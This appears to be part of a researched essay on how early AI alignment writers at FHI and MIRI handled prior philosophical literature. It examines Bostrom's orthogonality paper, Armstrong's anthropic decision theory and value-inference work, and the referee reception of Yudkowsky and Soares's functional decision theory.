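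The paper appeared in the journal *Minds and Machines*, and Bostrom also put it on his website. The website copy thanks three anonymous referees, so it dates from after the review, and readers can't tell from it which references the referees asked for. Of its 22 references, 13 (59%) are to outside work, if works by people at or associated with either institute count as internal. Yudkowsky's 2011 conference paper had a higher share of outside references, 78%.

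Bostrom handles philosophy much better than you would expect from the percentage. He considers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover moral truths and that believing them would move it to act. According to the *Humean theory of motivation*, a belief can't do this without a desire. That theory would answer the objection, but many philosophers reject it, so Bostrom gives three reasons why the orthogonality thesis may hold even if they are right. The machine might have some other desire strong enough to override the moral belief. It might be very intelligent without ever acquiring such beliefs. Or it might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

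In a footnote Bostrom names three recent defenders of the Humean theory. He describes what opponents would say but gives no source for the opposing view, although Thomas Nagel and John McDowell had both argued against the theory decades earlier. He does name Derek Parfit, who described a man who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays and would accept agony on a Tuesday to avoid a twinge on any other day. Parfit thought this preference was irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be excellent at predicting and planning, which is all Bostrom means by intelligence. He adds that a machine with those skills would be powerful whether or not philosophers called it rational.

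The nearest precedent for the instrumental convergence thesis is the work of Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher who argued in 2008 that advanced machines would develop "basic drives". Bostrom calls Omohundro's papers pioneering and says the underlying idea is the same. He objects to the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, whereas people can have good reasons to file a tax return without having a drive to do it. He adds that his treatment differs from Omohundro's in "more substantial ways" but doesn't say what they are.

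Bostrom cites nothing from machine ethics, though he comes close to its subject when he mentions the difficulty of giving a machine the goal its makers intend. He cites two papers on this difficulty, one by Yudkowsky and one by Daniel Dewey, who was also associated with MIRI. He may have thought work in machine ethics irrelevant because most machine ethicists had near-future robots in mind.

The paper leaves out machine ethics, even though referees reviewed it and colleagues commented on it. The people Bostrom thanks include Muehlhauser, who knew the field well.

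Bostrom knew moral philosophy, so ignorance of it can't explain the gaps in his work, though it does explain some of the gaps in Yudkowsky's. His website has a page called *Some additional old, moldy items*, which includes a paper on whether satisfying a desire matters more if the person has held it for longer, a specialist question in the theory of well-being. He notes next to the link that the paper "would have needed major revising", so readers of his unreviewed work were at least warned about its quality.

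### The chapter with Yudkowsky

Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* together for the *Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*. It is the only document here attributable to both institutes. The chapter begins with a bank whose lending software turns down black applicants although it has no information about race, perhaps because it uses their addresses, and ends with machines far more intelligent than people. Its sections draw on very different literatures, and 14 of its 22 references (64%) are to outside work.

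| Section of the chapter | Works cited | Works of moral philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| Software for particular tasks | 2 | 0 |
| Artificial general intelligence | 5 | 0 |
| Machines with moral status | 2 | 2 |
| Minds with exotic properties | 2 | 0 |
| Superintelligence | 9 | 0 |

The other two references are the volume that contained Yudkowsky's earlier chapters and a book on machine ethics.

The section on moral status reads most like academic ethics. Bostrom and Yudkowsky adopt a definition from the philosopher Frances Kamm, under which something has moral status if there are things we may or may not do to it for its own sake. They cite Mary Anne Warren on whether relationships or species membership can also confer that status. They then propose a Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, which holds that if two beings have the same abilities and experiences, it makes no moral difference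 that one has a brain and the other a silicon chip. They argue that denying this would be like racism, because what someone is made of matters as little as the colour of their skin.

Hilary Putnam, one of the best-known American philosophers of his time, had made this argument in a leading journal, the *Journal of Philosophy*, in 1964. He compared discrimination against robots for having hard bodies with discrimination against people for their skin colour. Bostrom and Yudkowsky name the principle and present it as their own, without citing Putnam, who had published its main argument almost half a century earlier. They also don't mention Peter Singer, whose defence of animals had made the comparison with racism famous. Here the criticism of early alignment writing applies to an Oxford philosopher in an academic handbook at least as much as to a blogger.

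The section on exotic minds covers less familiar ground, so its short list of sources is easier to excuse. It asks how long a prison sentence should be for a copy of a human mind that runs a thousand times faster than a brain, so that four calendar years would feel like four thousand. It also considers a copied mind that wants a large clan and keeps duplicating itself until neither the clan nor the welfare system can pay for the electricity. The chapter cites an earlier paper of Bostrom's for this case. It omits Hanson, who had described in 1994 how copying could drive such minds down to subsistence wages, although both authors had blogged with him. The need to keep a handbook chapter brief probably explains the omission, which can't be put down to contempt for academic philosophy.

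In the section on superintelligence, Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask how Archimedes could have built a machine whose ethics would be acceptable today. If he had given it the values of ancient Greece, it would have defended slavery forever, and random changes to its values would almost certainly have made them worse. The machine would have to recognise moral progress. Bostrom and Yudkowsky mention neither CEV, which was Yudkowsky's own answer to this problem, nor ideal advisor theories, the nearest equivalent in philosophy. They cite futurists, a science fiction writer, Omohundro and themselves.

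Bostrom and Yudkowsky call this the ultimate challenge of machine ethics and tell the discipline what it "must commit itself to", but they cite no machine ethicist in the body of the chapter. The one book on the subject, by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, appears under further reading with a one-line description. The volume's editors sent detailed comments on a draft, and the philosopher Rebecca Roache helped with the research, so at least three academics besides Bostrom could have noticed the missing citations.

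The chapter doesn't identify who wrote which section. The section on superintelligence uses Yudkowsky's example of a pill that makes a person want to kill, and it has the same gap as the rest of his writing on values, so he may have drafted it. The discussion of moral status is closer to Bostrom's style. But both men signed the whole chapter, and Bostrom knew enough moral philosophy to fill the gap.

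### Was FHI the scholarly institute?

The documents only partly support the conclusion, suggested by the two directors' backgrounds, that FHI was scholarly and MIRI was not.

| | Post on moral uncertainty | Technical report | *The Superintelligent Will* | Chapter with Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review | None | None | Three referees | The volume's editors |
| References | 0 | 20 | 22 | 22 |
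| Share from outside | No references | 15 of 20 (75%) | 13 of 22 (59%) | 14 of 22 (64%) |
| Names the nearest precedent | No | Only in the reference list | Yes | No |
| Engages with it | No | No, but answers three rival views | In part | No |

A reader could not tell from the references in Bostrom's blog posts that he was the one with the doctorate. In *Write your hypothetical apostasy*, Bostrom (2009) suggests that people who have defended a favourite view for years without reconsidering it should write the case against it themselves. This is a good exercise, but it relies on the writer to think of the objections, when critics may already have published better ones.

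Bostrom's training made a clear difference in the journal, where he stated positions that threatened his own, answered Parfit by name and credited Omohundro. Yudkowsky's references to philosophy, by contrast, hardly improved when he wrote for a conference. The format explanation therefore fits Bostrom well, at least for what he chose to disclose, but fits Yudkowsky badly, perhaps because an academic outlet can only bring out a habit the author already has. The selection explanation does not easily account for Bostrom's posts, since he had the training and did not avoid journals.

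Bostrom neglected machine ethics in every format. In 2009 three visiting fellows at MIRI had answered the machine ethicists, although they too thought the field unsuited to very intelligent machines. In the next few years Bostrom wrote a refereed article and a handbook chapter on closely related questions without answering the machine ethicists. This contrast between FHI and MIRI is the reverse of what their reputations suggest. Bostrom's readers at both institutes shared his view of which work mattered, and the nine internal references in *The Superintelligent Will* came from the same small circle. Referees and editors from outside that circle accepted the omission.

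## Stuart Armstrong's work at FHI in forum posts, reports and papers

Bostrom blogged rarely, so there are only a few of his posts for comparison. Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician by training who worked under Bostrom at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), posted on LessWrong for years while also writing for academic readers. He wrote or co-wrote six of the 26 technical reports on FHI's list, and by 2018 he was also affiliated with MIRI. Seven philosophy journals rejected his theory of how to act when you don't know which of several identical observers you are. A leading machine learning conference accepted his paper on inferring people's values from their behaviour, and published the referees' reports.

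### Sleeping Beauty and the price of a coupon

Anthropic reasoning is about what people should conclude from existing, or from existing at a particular place and time. Its standard puzzle is Sleeping Beauty. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday, without telling her the day, and then put her back to sleep. If the coin landed heads, they never wake her again. If it landed tails, they give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday and wake her once more on Tuesday. The puzzle is how likely Beauty should think heads is when she wakes.

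"Halfers" answer 1/2, because she knew she would be woken and has learned nothing new. "Thirders" answer 1/3, because they count three situations that feel the same to her as equally likely: Monday after heads, Monday after tails, and Tuesday after tails.

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2011) asks what Beauty should do, without taking sides on what probability she should give to heads. Each time she wakes, she is offered a coupon that costs £x and pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Suppose she wants the money only for a cause, such as helping orphans. If the coin landed heads, she buys one worthless coupon and loses £x. If it landed tails, she buys two and gains £2(1 − x). Her expected gain in pounds is ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 1.5x, so she should buy at any price below £2/3, as a thirder would.

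Now suppose she cares about the average gain of her different versions. Tails is then worth only 1 − x to her, so her expected gain is ½(1 − x) − ½x = ½ − x, and she should pay up to £1/2, as a halfer would. Armstrong thinks that versions who care only about themselves should have the same limit, because the calculation is the same for them. In his oddest case, the two versions hate each other, so each one's gain cancels the other's and the coupon is worth nothing to either.

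The chance of heads is 1/2 in all of these calculations. Armstrong concludes that people disagree about the puzzle partly because the story doesn't say what Beauty wants. Under his general rule, *anthropic decision theory*, Beauty should find all the decisions linked to her own, such as those of copies who will reason exactly as she does. She should then act as if she controlled all of them at once, using the probabilities an outside observer would give.

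Armstrong applies the rule to Bostrom's thought experiment of the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists are about to test whether the universe contains a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion. The philosopher, who reasons like a thirder, offers odds of a trillion trillion to one on the larger universe. Under Armstrong's theory, a selfish philosopher would bet at even odds. One who wanted the greatest total good would still accept the enormous odds, but he would no longer look foolish, because in the larger universe a trillion trillion others like him would win the same bet.

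### The forum post and the report

The nearest precedent for Armstrong's treatment of Sleeping Beauty is a 2010 paper by the philosopher R. A. Briggs. Under causal decision theory, Beauty counts only what her own choice brings about, while under evidential decision theory she also counts what it reveals about her other self's choice. Briggs argued that thirders are safe from a clever bookmaker if they follow the causal theory, and halfers if they follow the evidential one. With Armstrong's coupon, Beauty pays up to £2/3 under either safe combination. A causal thirder gives tails a probability of 2/3 and counts one coupon, while an evidential halfer gives tails a probability of 1/2 but counts both coupons.

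Armstrong had noticed an equivalence of this kind himself. In an early version of the paper, he points out that people with different beliefs about heads may still agree on every decision, and he doubts that the beliefs mean much in that case. But that version's 11 references don't include Briggs's paper, which was about a year old, or anything by Joseph Halpern or Christopher Hitchcock, who had both written about Sleeping Beauty in 2004.

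The September 2017 version, which FHI also issued as a technical report, has 31 references. Armstrong now cites all three and replies to Briggs. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017) is a useful comparison, because its subject is close to Briggs's and its author thanks anonymous reviewers for improving it significantly. It also cites Frank Arntzenius, Kai Draper and Joel Pust, whom Armstrong omits, but by then he knew most of the same literature. He was also hearing from more people. In 2011 he thanked nine individuals, nearly all from FHI, MIRI or LessWrong, and in 2017 he also thanked philosophers who worked on anthropic probability.

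At about the same time, he wrote a forum post, *The Doomsday argument in anthropic decision theory*, on a topic the new version also covers. According to the Doomsday argument, we are more likely to find ourselves among the first hundred billion humans if few more will ever live, so humanity will probably die out sooner than we would otherwise expect. In 2011 Armstrong had found no good way to state this argument in terms of decisions. In the post he states it using an agent who wants to maximize average welfare and therefore divides every gain by the number of people who ever live.

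Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of surviving, and that a trillion people will ever live if it survives but only a hundred billion if it doesn't. A £1 coupon that pays if humanity survives pays out only in the outcome where the money counts for less. A £1 coupon on a coin toss is just as likely to pay, but on Armstrong's formula the agent values it 5.5 times as highly. An observer who assumed the agent was maximising total welfare would infer that it gave humanity a 9% chance of survival. The agent behaves as if doom were near, even though it believes the chance of survival is 50%.

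The report has a shorter version of this passage, in which Armstrong credits Brandon Carter and W. H. McCrea with the Doomsday argument and Dennis Dieks with a standard reply to it. In the post he names no earlier writer. He had cited all three in 2011, so he knew their work and left it out. This comparison is better evidence than most of the earlier ones that the format affected what writers said about prior work, because the author, the institute and the idea are the same and the two texts are close in time.

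In a comment on the post, a LessWrong user raised a different precedent, *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai had proposed on the forum in 2009. Under this theory, agents choose the policy they would have wanted before they learned which situation they were in. The user asked why Armstrong needed another name for what looked like the same thing. Armstrong agreed that his theory was "nothing but a fragment" of Dai's, applied to anthropic problems. He had hoped that it would lead philosophers to the full theory. Neither version's reference list includes anything by Dai, although Armstrong thanks him in the early one. An academic reader of the 2017 report would learn about Briggs from the references but not about Dai, so moving to an academic format can also hide a precedent that appeared only on a forum.

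### Seven journals

In the comments under *The Doomsday argument in anthropic decision theory*, Armstrong explained why the theory had never appeared in a journal. He had submitted it to *Philosophical Quarterly*, *Philosophical Review*, *Mind*, *Synthese*, *Erkenntnis*, the *Journal of Philosophy* and the *Harvard Review of Philosophy*. Some rejected it outright, and others rejected it after he made the changes they asked for. It came close to acceptance a few times.

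By his account, some referees thought the paper wasn't important enough, and others believed the puzzle was about probabilities and disliked an approach based on decisions. Some criticised his explanations but disagreed about what was wrong with them. He doesn't mention any referee pointing out missing literature.

Armstrong himself saw one gap in the paper, which called other philosophers' question meaningless without quoting the work on probability and decision theory that might have supported this claim. Dai suggested that he try adding it. The September 2017 report does list classic works on the foundations of probability by Richard Cox, Bruno de Finetti and E. T. Jaynes, so Armstrong may have been thinking of the earlier manuscripts.

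The referees' account isn't public, but if Armstrong is right, the rejections had little to do with how he treated prior work. This case then doesn't support the idea that journals merely filter out papers that ignore the literature. It fits better with the view that writing for referees improves a paper even when they reject it, since his references nearly tripled over the years he was trying to publish. But six more years of reading might have led to the same increase.

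Armstrong's explanation was that many philosophers work on anthropic *probability* and hardly any on anthropic reasoning in general. He wrote that his paper was "an interesting irrelevance" to those who work on probability. Specialist referees know which papers an author should have read, but they also have firm views about which questions are worth asking.

Dai answered with a story of his own. As an intern at an industrial research lab, he had found a fairly simple improvement to a widely used cryptographic method. He spent a month or two writing it up with a former professor's help and sent it to a leading conference. The reviewers rejected it, and their comments were too short to show him how to improve the paper. He thought none of them had understood the main idea. His mentor wasn't surprised and asked where they should submit it next. Dai decided instead to give up academic publishing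 and post his ideas to mailing lists, where interested people would reply at once. Armstrong pointed out that he had been doing that as well, and that many academics do both.

Dai's story is evidence about how carefully some reviewers read, and it doesn't involve missing references. It also complicates the selection explanation, since Dai distrusted academic publishing because he had tried it, and he still searched the literature, as his comments in the 2019 thread on moral parliaments show.

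Another participant, who greatly respected both men, reported "a bit more pleasant" experiences and knew many ordinary researchers who published regularly. This participant said that learning what a journal's readers want is hard and takes a great deal of "academic market research", but that the work ends up stronger and more appealing. Someone in the thread also guessed that ideas far from the mainstream are much harder to publish, and recalled that Geoffrey Hinton had struggled to get early deep learning papers accepted.

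### Reading values off behaviour

The other idea concerns *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a machine learns what people want by watching them. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), show that this can't work without assumptions about how rational people are. They split a person into a *reward function*, which gives the value the person places on each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns these values into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The machine sees only the behaviour, which many different pairs of reward function and planner would produce.

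Fred, who asked for box A in Yudkowsky's essay on CEV because he thought the diamond was in it, shows how bad the problem is. All these accounts fit what he did:

| What Fred wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| The diamond | Sensibly, but he is wrong about where it is |
| Box A for its own sake | Perfectly |
| Anything except box A | He always picks what he wants least |
| Nothing | He takes box A regardless |
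| Not to have the diamond | He does what a mistaken diamond lover would do |

More observation wouldn't settle the question, because Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the machine already knows what Fred would do in every possible situation. The natural remedy is Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program describing a planner and a reward function. The accounts in the three middle rows need little more than a record of Fred's behaviour.

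The sensible account in the top row also has to specify Fred's errors. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of a human planner would have to include many such details. The bottom row reverses both the values and the planner, which takes only a few extra characters. A machine that selects simple explanations will therefore tend to settle on a wrong account, and it can't distinguish what Fred wants from the opposite.

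Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that the machine needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree on when somebody is behaving irrationally. A weaker part of the argument is the conjecture, which the two don't prove, that the sensible account is more complex than its rivals. Simplicity also depends on the programming language used to measure it. The reversal in the bottom row relies less on this conjecture and is enough to make the problem serious.

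### Philosophers of interpretation

W. V. Quine argued in 1960 that a linguist could write incompatible manuals for translating an unknown language, and all of them could fit everything its speakers did. In the 1970s, Donald Davidson extended this problem from words to minds. An interpreter can't work out what people believe without knowing what they mean and want, or vice versa. Davidson's solution was the *principle of charity*, under which interpreters have to assume that people are mostly rational, mostly right, and mostly want sensible things. He didn't think observation could establish this, because interpreting observations of people already requires assuming it. Daniel Dennett similarly held that we attribute to others the beliefs and desires they ought to have in their situation, and predict that they will act on them.

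Charity is very close to what Mindermann and Armstrong call a normative assumption, but none of the three philosophers is among their 54 references. Their result about simplicity is new, but the general claim is not. A literature search would also have helped with their next step, choosing the assumptions. If a machine assumed that Fred was as rational as possible, it would infer that he wanted box A for its own sake. Richard Grandy had proposed in 1973 that interpreters should look for beliefs and desires connected to one another and to the world as the interpreters' own are, which leaves room for ordinary human mistakes.

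The philosophers would also have asked whether there is any fact about Fred's values beyond the best interpretation of his behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong's view on this question isn't clear, because they write of the "genuine" human reward function but define a reasonable reward function as one that agrees with human judgements.

The paper cites two philosophers. It mentions John Rawls's reflective equilibrium once, as one of many proposals that have been "underdefined and disputed". It cites David Hume for the principle that one cannot derive what *ought* to be from what *is*, and presents its own result as an instance of that principle. The match is poor, because what a person wants is a fact about that person, not a claim about what they ought to want or what a machine ought to do about it.

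### What the referees asked for

NeurIPS (2018) published three reviews of the paper. One reviewer wanted experiments with people and more discussion of economists' work on rationality, but didn't name any of it. Another liked the comparison with Hume. None of the three mentioned the philosophy of interpretation.

The third referee compared the theorem with its nearest precedent in machine learning, a 2017 study by Tom Everitt and colleagues of a machine that sees a corrupted version of its goal. They proved that, without assumptions about the corruption, any policy might do at least half as badly as the worst possible one. Mindermann and Armstrong had cited this work and called their own theorem "analogous". The referee replied that it looked identical, asked what their new proof added, and urged them to emphasize simplicity instead, where the paper was original. In the published version,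 Mindermann and Armstrong credit the theorem to Everitt and colleagues and give no proof of their own. The title may have changed for the same reason. When the Future of Humanity Institute announced that the conference had accepted the paper, it was still called *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, with no mention of Occam's razor.

Mindermann and Armstrong had cited this earlier paper, and the referee made them say how much of their result was already in it. Nobody had made Muehlhauser and Helm do the same when they cited Sobel. Mindermann and Armstrong thank three of the earlier paper's five authors, including Everitt, so they almost certainly knew the work, and only a specialist would have seen that they were giving it too little credit.

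| | Forum post, 2017 | Early version, 2011 | FHI report, 2017 | NeurIPS paper, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Anthropic decisions | Anthropic decisions | Anthropic decisions | Inferring values |
| References | None listed | 11 | 31 | 54 |
| Share from outside | None listed | 9 of 11 (82%) | 26 of 31 (84%) | About 48 of 54 (89%) |
| Names the nearest precedent | No | No | Yes | In machine learning, not in philosophy |
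| Engages with it | No | No | Yes | In machine learning, not in philosophy |

Conference review thus improved how the paper treated machine learning, but the paper still neglected philosophy. One referee called its literature review thorough. The referee who asked for economics found the paper "somewhat original" within machine learning, but admitted not knowing the research on human psychology well enough to judge its originality more widely. The conference had chosen referees who could judge the machine learning. A philosophy journal could have found referees who knew Davidson, but Armstrong's experience with seven such journals had given him little reason to try another.

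## MIRI's decision theory and logic papers before outside reviewers

The referees of Mindermann and Armstrong's paper knew machine learning but overlooked the philosophy that the paper repeated. Some of MIRI's papers went to reviewers who knew the earlier work much better, and many of those reviewers' comments are public. A philosopher refereed a paper on Yudkowsky's decision theory for a journal and later posted most of his report. A funder had computer scientists assess three of MIRI's papers on logic and prediction.

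### Newcomb's problem

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) starts from a puzzle that philosophers have argued about since 1969. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time sets out two boxes, a transparent box A that holds $1,000 and an opaque box B. She put $1,000,000 in box B if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both. She has gone, and the agent now has to choose between taking only box B and taking both.

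| | She expected one box | She expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under causal decision theory, the agent should take both boxes, because the choice can't change what is in box B and both boxes pay $1,000 more in either column. Under evidential decision theory, the agent should take only box B, because the choice is evidence of what the predictor expected. An agent who takes only box B can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and one who takes both can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000.

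Evidential theory does worse in another puzzle. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a hidden lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. An evidential agent won't smoke because smoking would be a sign of the lesion, even though abstaining wouldn't remove it. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that a rational agent must either take both boxes and smoke, or take one box and abstain.

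Yudkowsky thought an agent could take one box in Newcomb's problem and still smoke in the smoking lesion problem. He outlined his *timeless decision theory* on LessWrong in 2009 and set it out in a MIRI report in 2010. In this theory, agents choose as if they were choosing the output of their decision procedure, wherever that procedure runs. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, call their later version *functional decision theory* (FDT). They compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world, which both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 although neither affects the other. A good predictor has a model of the agent's procedure in her head, and its output nearly always matches the procedure's. A lesion contains no such model, so the agent can ignore it when deciding whether to smoke.

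The 2010 report supports this distinction with a thought experiment in which a causal agent is offered two binding contracts in advance, one to take a single box and one not to smoke. She will sign the first because it makes the predictor likely to fill box B, and refuse the second because it has no effect on the lesion. The two puzzles must therefore differ in a way that matters to the decision.

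FDT has stranger consequences in a case of blackmail. A blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret, costing her victim $1,000,000, unless he pays her $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that he will pay. Under both standard theories, he should pay once her letter arrives. Under FDT, and in Yudkowsky and Soares's view, he should refuse even then, because she rarely targets people whose procedure outputs a refusal. If she wrongly expects payment from such people 0.09% of the time, refusing costs them 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, which is less than the $1,000 they would lose by paying.

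Yudkowsky and Soares admit a large gap in their theory. The theory requires the agent to imagine her procedure giving an output that it does not give, which is like imagining that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. They have no satisfactory account of how to do this, though they point out that mathematicians often reason about unproved and possibly false statements.

### Philosophers with similar theories

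| Precedent | What the agent should do | Treatment in *Functional Decision Theory* |
|---|---|---|
| David Gauthier, constrained maximisation (1986) | Be disposed to cooperate with others who have the same disposition, and act on it when the time comes | Names a 1994 article of his, but not this book |
| Edward McClennen, resolute choice (1990) | Make the best plan in advance and keep to it, even when breaking it would later pay | Not named |
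| Justin Fisher, disposition-based decision theory (unpublished) | Act on the disposition that it is best to have | Not named |
| Christopher Meacham, cohesive decision theory (2010) | Do what you would have wanted to bind yourself to do | Named |
| Wolfgang Spohn (2012) | Include your own decision in your picture of what causes what, and take one box | Named |

The nearest precedent depends on the date. Meacham's and Spohn's papers came out after Yudkowsky had described his theory on LessWrong, so the nearest precedents for his posts there are Gauthier and McClennen. Yudkowsky was also better informed about this field than about ethics. In an unrefereed forum post of August 2009, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, he sent readers to Judea Pearl's book on causality and to *Paradoxes of Rationality and Cooperation*, a 1985 anthology with a chapter by Gauthier on constrained maximisation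 and one by McClennen on resolute choice. Anyone who followed his advice would have found both precedents.

By 2015 MIRI's researchers had also found the newer papers. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) cites both Meacham and Spohn. It is a preprint, so the referees who read *Functional Decision Theory* a few years later can't have suggested those citations.

The closest earlier work to *Functional Decision Theory* is Meacham's. Yudkowsky and Soares sum up their theory by writing that FDT agents "always act as they would have precommitted to act", which is very nearly his rule. The philosopher Preston Greene later treated FDT as an improved version of Meacham's theory. The May 2018 preprint has 47 references, about 43 of them (91%) from outside MIRI, FHI and their forums. It mentions Meacham once, in a sentence that lists him with Spohn, Gauthier and three others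 as writers who explored "ideas reminiscent of FDT". Yudkowsky and Soares do not say what any of the six proposed. They claim as their own contribution a single simple rule that doesn't need adjusting for each new problem, but a reader can't tell which of the six lacked such a rule.

Gauthier's 1994 article deserved more than a mention, because it gives a reason to doubt Yudkowsky and Soares's advice about blackmail. By then Gauthier thought that agents should keep a promise as long as they are better off than if they had never made it, but should not carry out a threat that has failed, since doing so would leave them worse off than if they had never made it. A victim who refuses to pay after the blackmail letter has arrived is in much the same position. His known willingness to refuse was supposed to deter the blackmailer, but it didn't, and refusing now costs him $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and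 Soares reply to the general worry that refusing is odd, but not to Gauthier's argument.

Yudkowsky and Soares engage with the philosophers they disagree with. They reject Gibbard and Harper's claim that nobody can consistently take one box and smoke, and they answer James Joyce's defence of causal theory, which is that the predictor rewards irrational people. One of them had also discussed the matter with Joyce in person. The paper therefore doesn't neglect philosophy, but it gives only one sentence to philosophers with similar views, such as Gauthier and Meacham. A comparison with them would have shown what was new. Gauthier's and Meacham's agents think about their own dispositions or commitments, whereas an FDT agent treats its choice as settling what every copy of its procedure does, even a distant copy that shares no history with it.

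### A referee's report

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh who works on decision theory, refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on functional decision theory for a philosophy journal. He explains in a blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory*, that he recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper because it had already been through one round of revisions. He published parts of his report because Yudkowsky and Soares were well known outside academia and he wanted to explain why academic philosophers had not taken up their theory.

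Only the fifth of the six numbered points in the extracts is entirely about missing literature. In it, Schwarz writes that FDT closely resembles Fisher's theory and the proposal in Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*, that the paper mentions neither, and that it should explain how FDT relates to them. The preprint's reference to Gauthier's later article may or may not have been in the manuscript he read, but it would not have satisfied him, since he wanted an explanation.

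Schwarz's sixth point was that the criticisms of the two standard theories were mostly unoriginal, superficial or mistaken. He objected that Yudkowsky and Soares ignore almost all the detailed versions of causal theory, and that defenders of evidential theory such as Arif Ahmed and Huw Price had already replied to the medical cases. The paper lists Ahmed's book in its references and discusses an older reply to those cases, but Schwarz evidently expected Yudkowsky and Soares to address the newer one.

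The other four points concern the theory itself. Schwarz found that the paper gives two different rules without distinguishing them. Sometimes it tells agents to consider what would happen if they took one box, and sometimes what would happen if FDT recommended taking one box. Only the second question makes sense in the blackmail case, because FDT's case for refusing depends on situations in which no letter arrives and there is nothing to refuse.

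Schwarz also criticized the gap that Yudkowsky and Soares had admitted. In mathematics, anything follows from a false assumption. If agents assume that FDT outputs "take both" when it outputs "take one", they can derive that box B is empty, that it holds a million dollars, and that it contains a round square. The agents' probabilities would also no longer obey the laws of probability, so Schwarz doubted Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that they could use a theorem of Joyce's to put FDT on the same footing as causal decision theory.

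Schwarz's remaining objection is to the claim that FDT agents do better. They receive fewer blackmail letters, but anyone who has already received one does better by paying. He also gives a case in which FDT agents seem to do worse over a whole lifetime. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. He therefore follows FDT by having children, and is miserable. A causal agent in his place would stay childless, because his father's choice was long past.

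Schwarz still thought the paper made a significant point and could probably have been published after more rounds of revision. He said it was rejected mainly because its presentation was not clear and accurate enough. The preprint contains at least one slip. After the example with an error rate of 0.09%, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the victim should pay if the rate is 0.011%. At that rate refusing would cost only $110 on average, so they presumably meant 0.11%.

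Better references would have answered one and a half of the six points, so this episode doesn't fit the idea that journals keep MIRI's work out because it lacks citations. However, the missing comparison and the unclear argument may be connected. Schwarz suggested that agents could simply suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes one box", which is possible and requires no false mathematics. Fisher and Gauthier had proposed something similar. To explain why they rejected this simpler supposition, Yudkowsky and Soares would have had to defend the most unusual part of their theory.

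### The replies, and a second critic

The first commenter on Schwarz's blog argued that the cases in which FDT does worse are impossible, because a perfect predictor would never have blackmailed someone who refuses. Schwarz answered that he had meant predictors who sometimes make mistakes. In January 2019, a LessWrong user called dxu posted a longer defence in a comment. dxu argued that the blackmailer has to imagine people receiving the letter to predict what they will do, so someone who seems to be holding a letter might exist only in her imagination. In that case, whether they refuse determines whether she writes to the real person. Sixteen months later, a reader told Schwarz about this comment. He replied that he was sure he was real and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical.

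William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who co-wrote a book on moral uncertainty with Ord, posted *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* on LessWrong in September 2019. He observed that many people on the forum took FDT very seriously while academic decision theorists did not, and that hardly any of the academics had publicly explained why.

MacAskill's best-known example has two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, long dead, put the bomb there because she expected the agent to take the right box, and she wrote a note saying so. If she had expected the agent to take the left box, she would not have put a bomb in it. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. FDT recommends the left box, since agents who take it save $100 and almost never find a bomb there. He thought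 this plainly wrong for an agent who can see the bomb, because no uncertainty remains and taking the left box means certain death.

FDT's defenders accept the result. They answer that a policy should be judged by how well it does across all the agents the predictor might have faced, and that the case describes only the one agent in a trillion trillion whom she misjudged. MacAskill thought they were confusing the best disposition to have with the best act to perform. Critics of Gauthier had made the same objection since the 1980s, so a section on Gauthier in the original paper would have let Yudkowsky and Soares answer it before MacAskill raised it.

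MacAskill also used their calculator example to argue against FDT. He imagined a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and the reverse. The two calculators compute different functions if the sign means "negative" in that country, but the same function in different notation if it means "positive", even though their physical workings are the same whichever it means. There may therefore be no fact about whether the predictor runs the same procedure as the agent, and FDT's advice depends on whether it does.

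MacAskill's complaints in *A critique of functional decision theory* (2019), like Schwarz's, are mostly about the argument. He also conceded that his own note lacked proper references. Like Bostrom in his posts on Overcoming Bias, MacAskill was a trained philosopher who cited less when he wrote for a forum. Schwarz, however, ended a later post on his personal blog with a reference list that includes Fisher, McClennen, Meacham and Spohn as well as Yudkowsky and Soares.

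### The version in a philosophy journal

The theory did get into a leading journal. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presents it over 30 pages in the *Journal of Philosophy*, one of the seven journals that had rejected Armstrong's paper on anthropic decisions. Benjamin Levinstein is an academic philosopher, and Yudkowsky is not an author.

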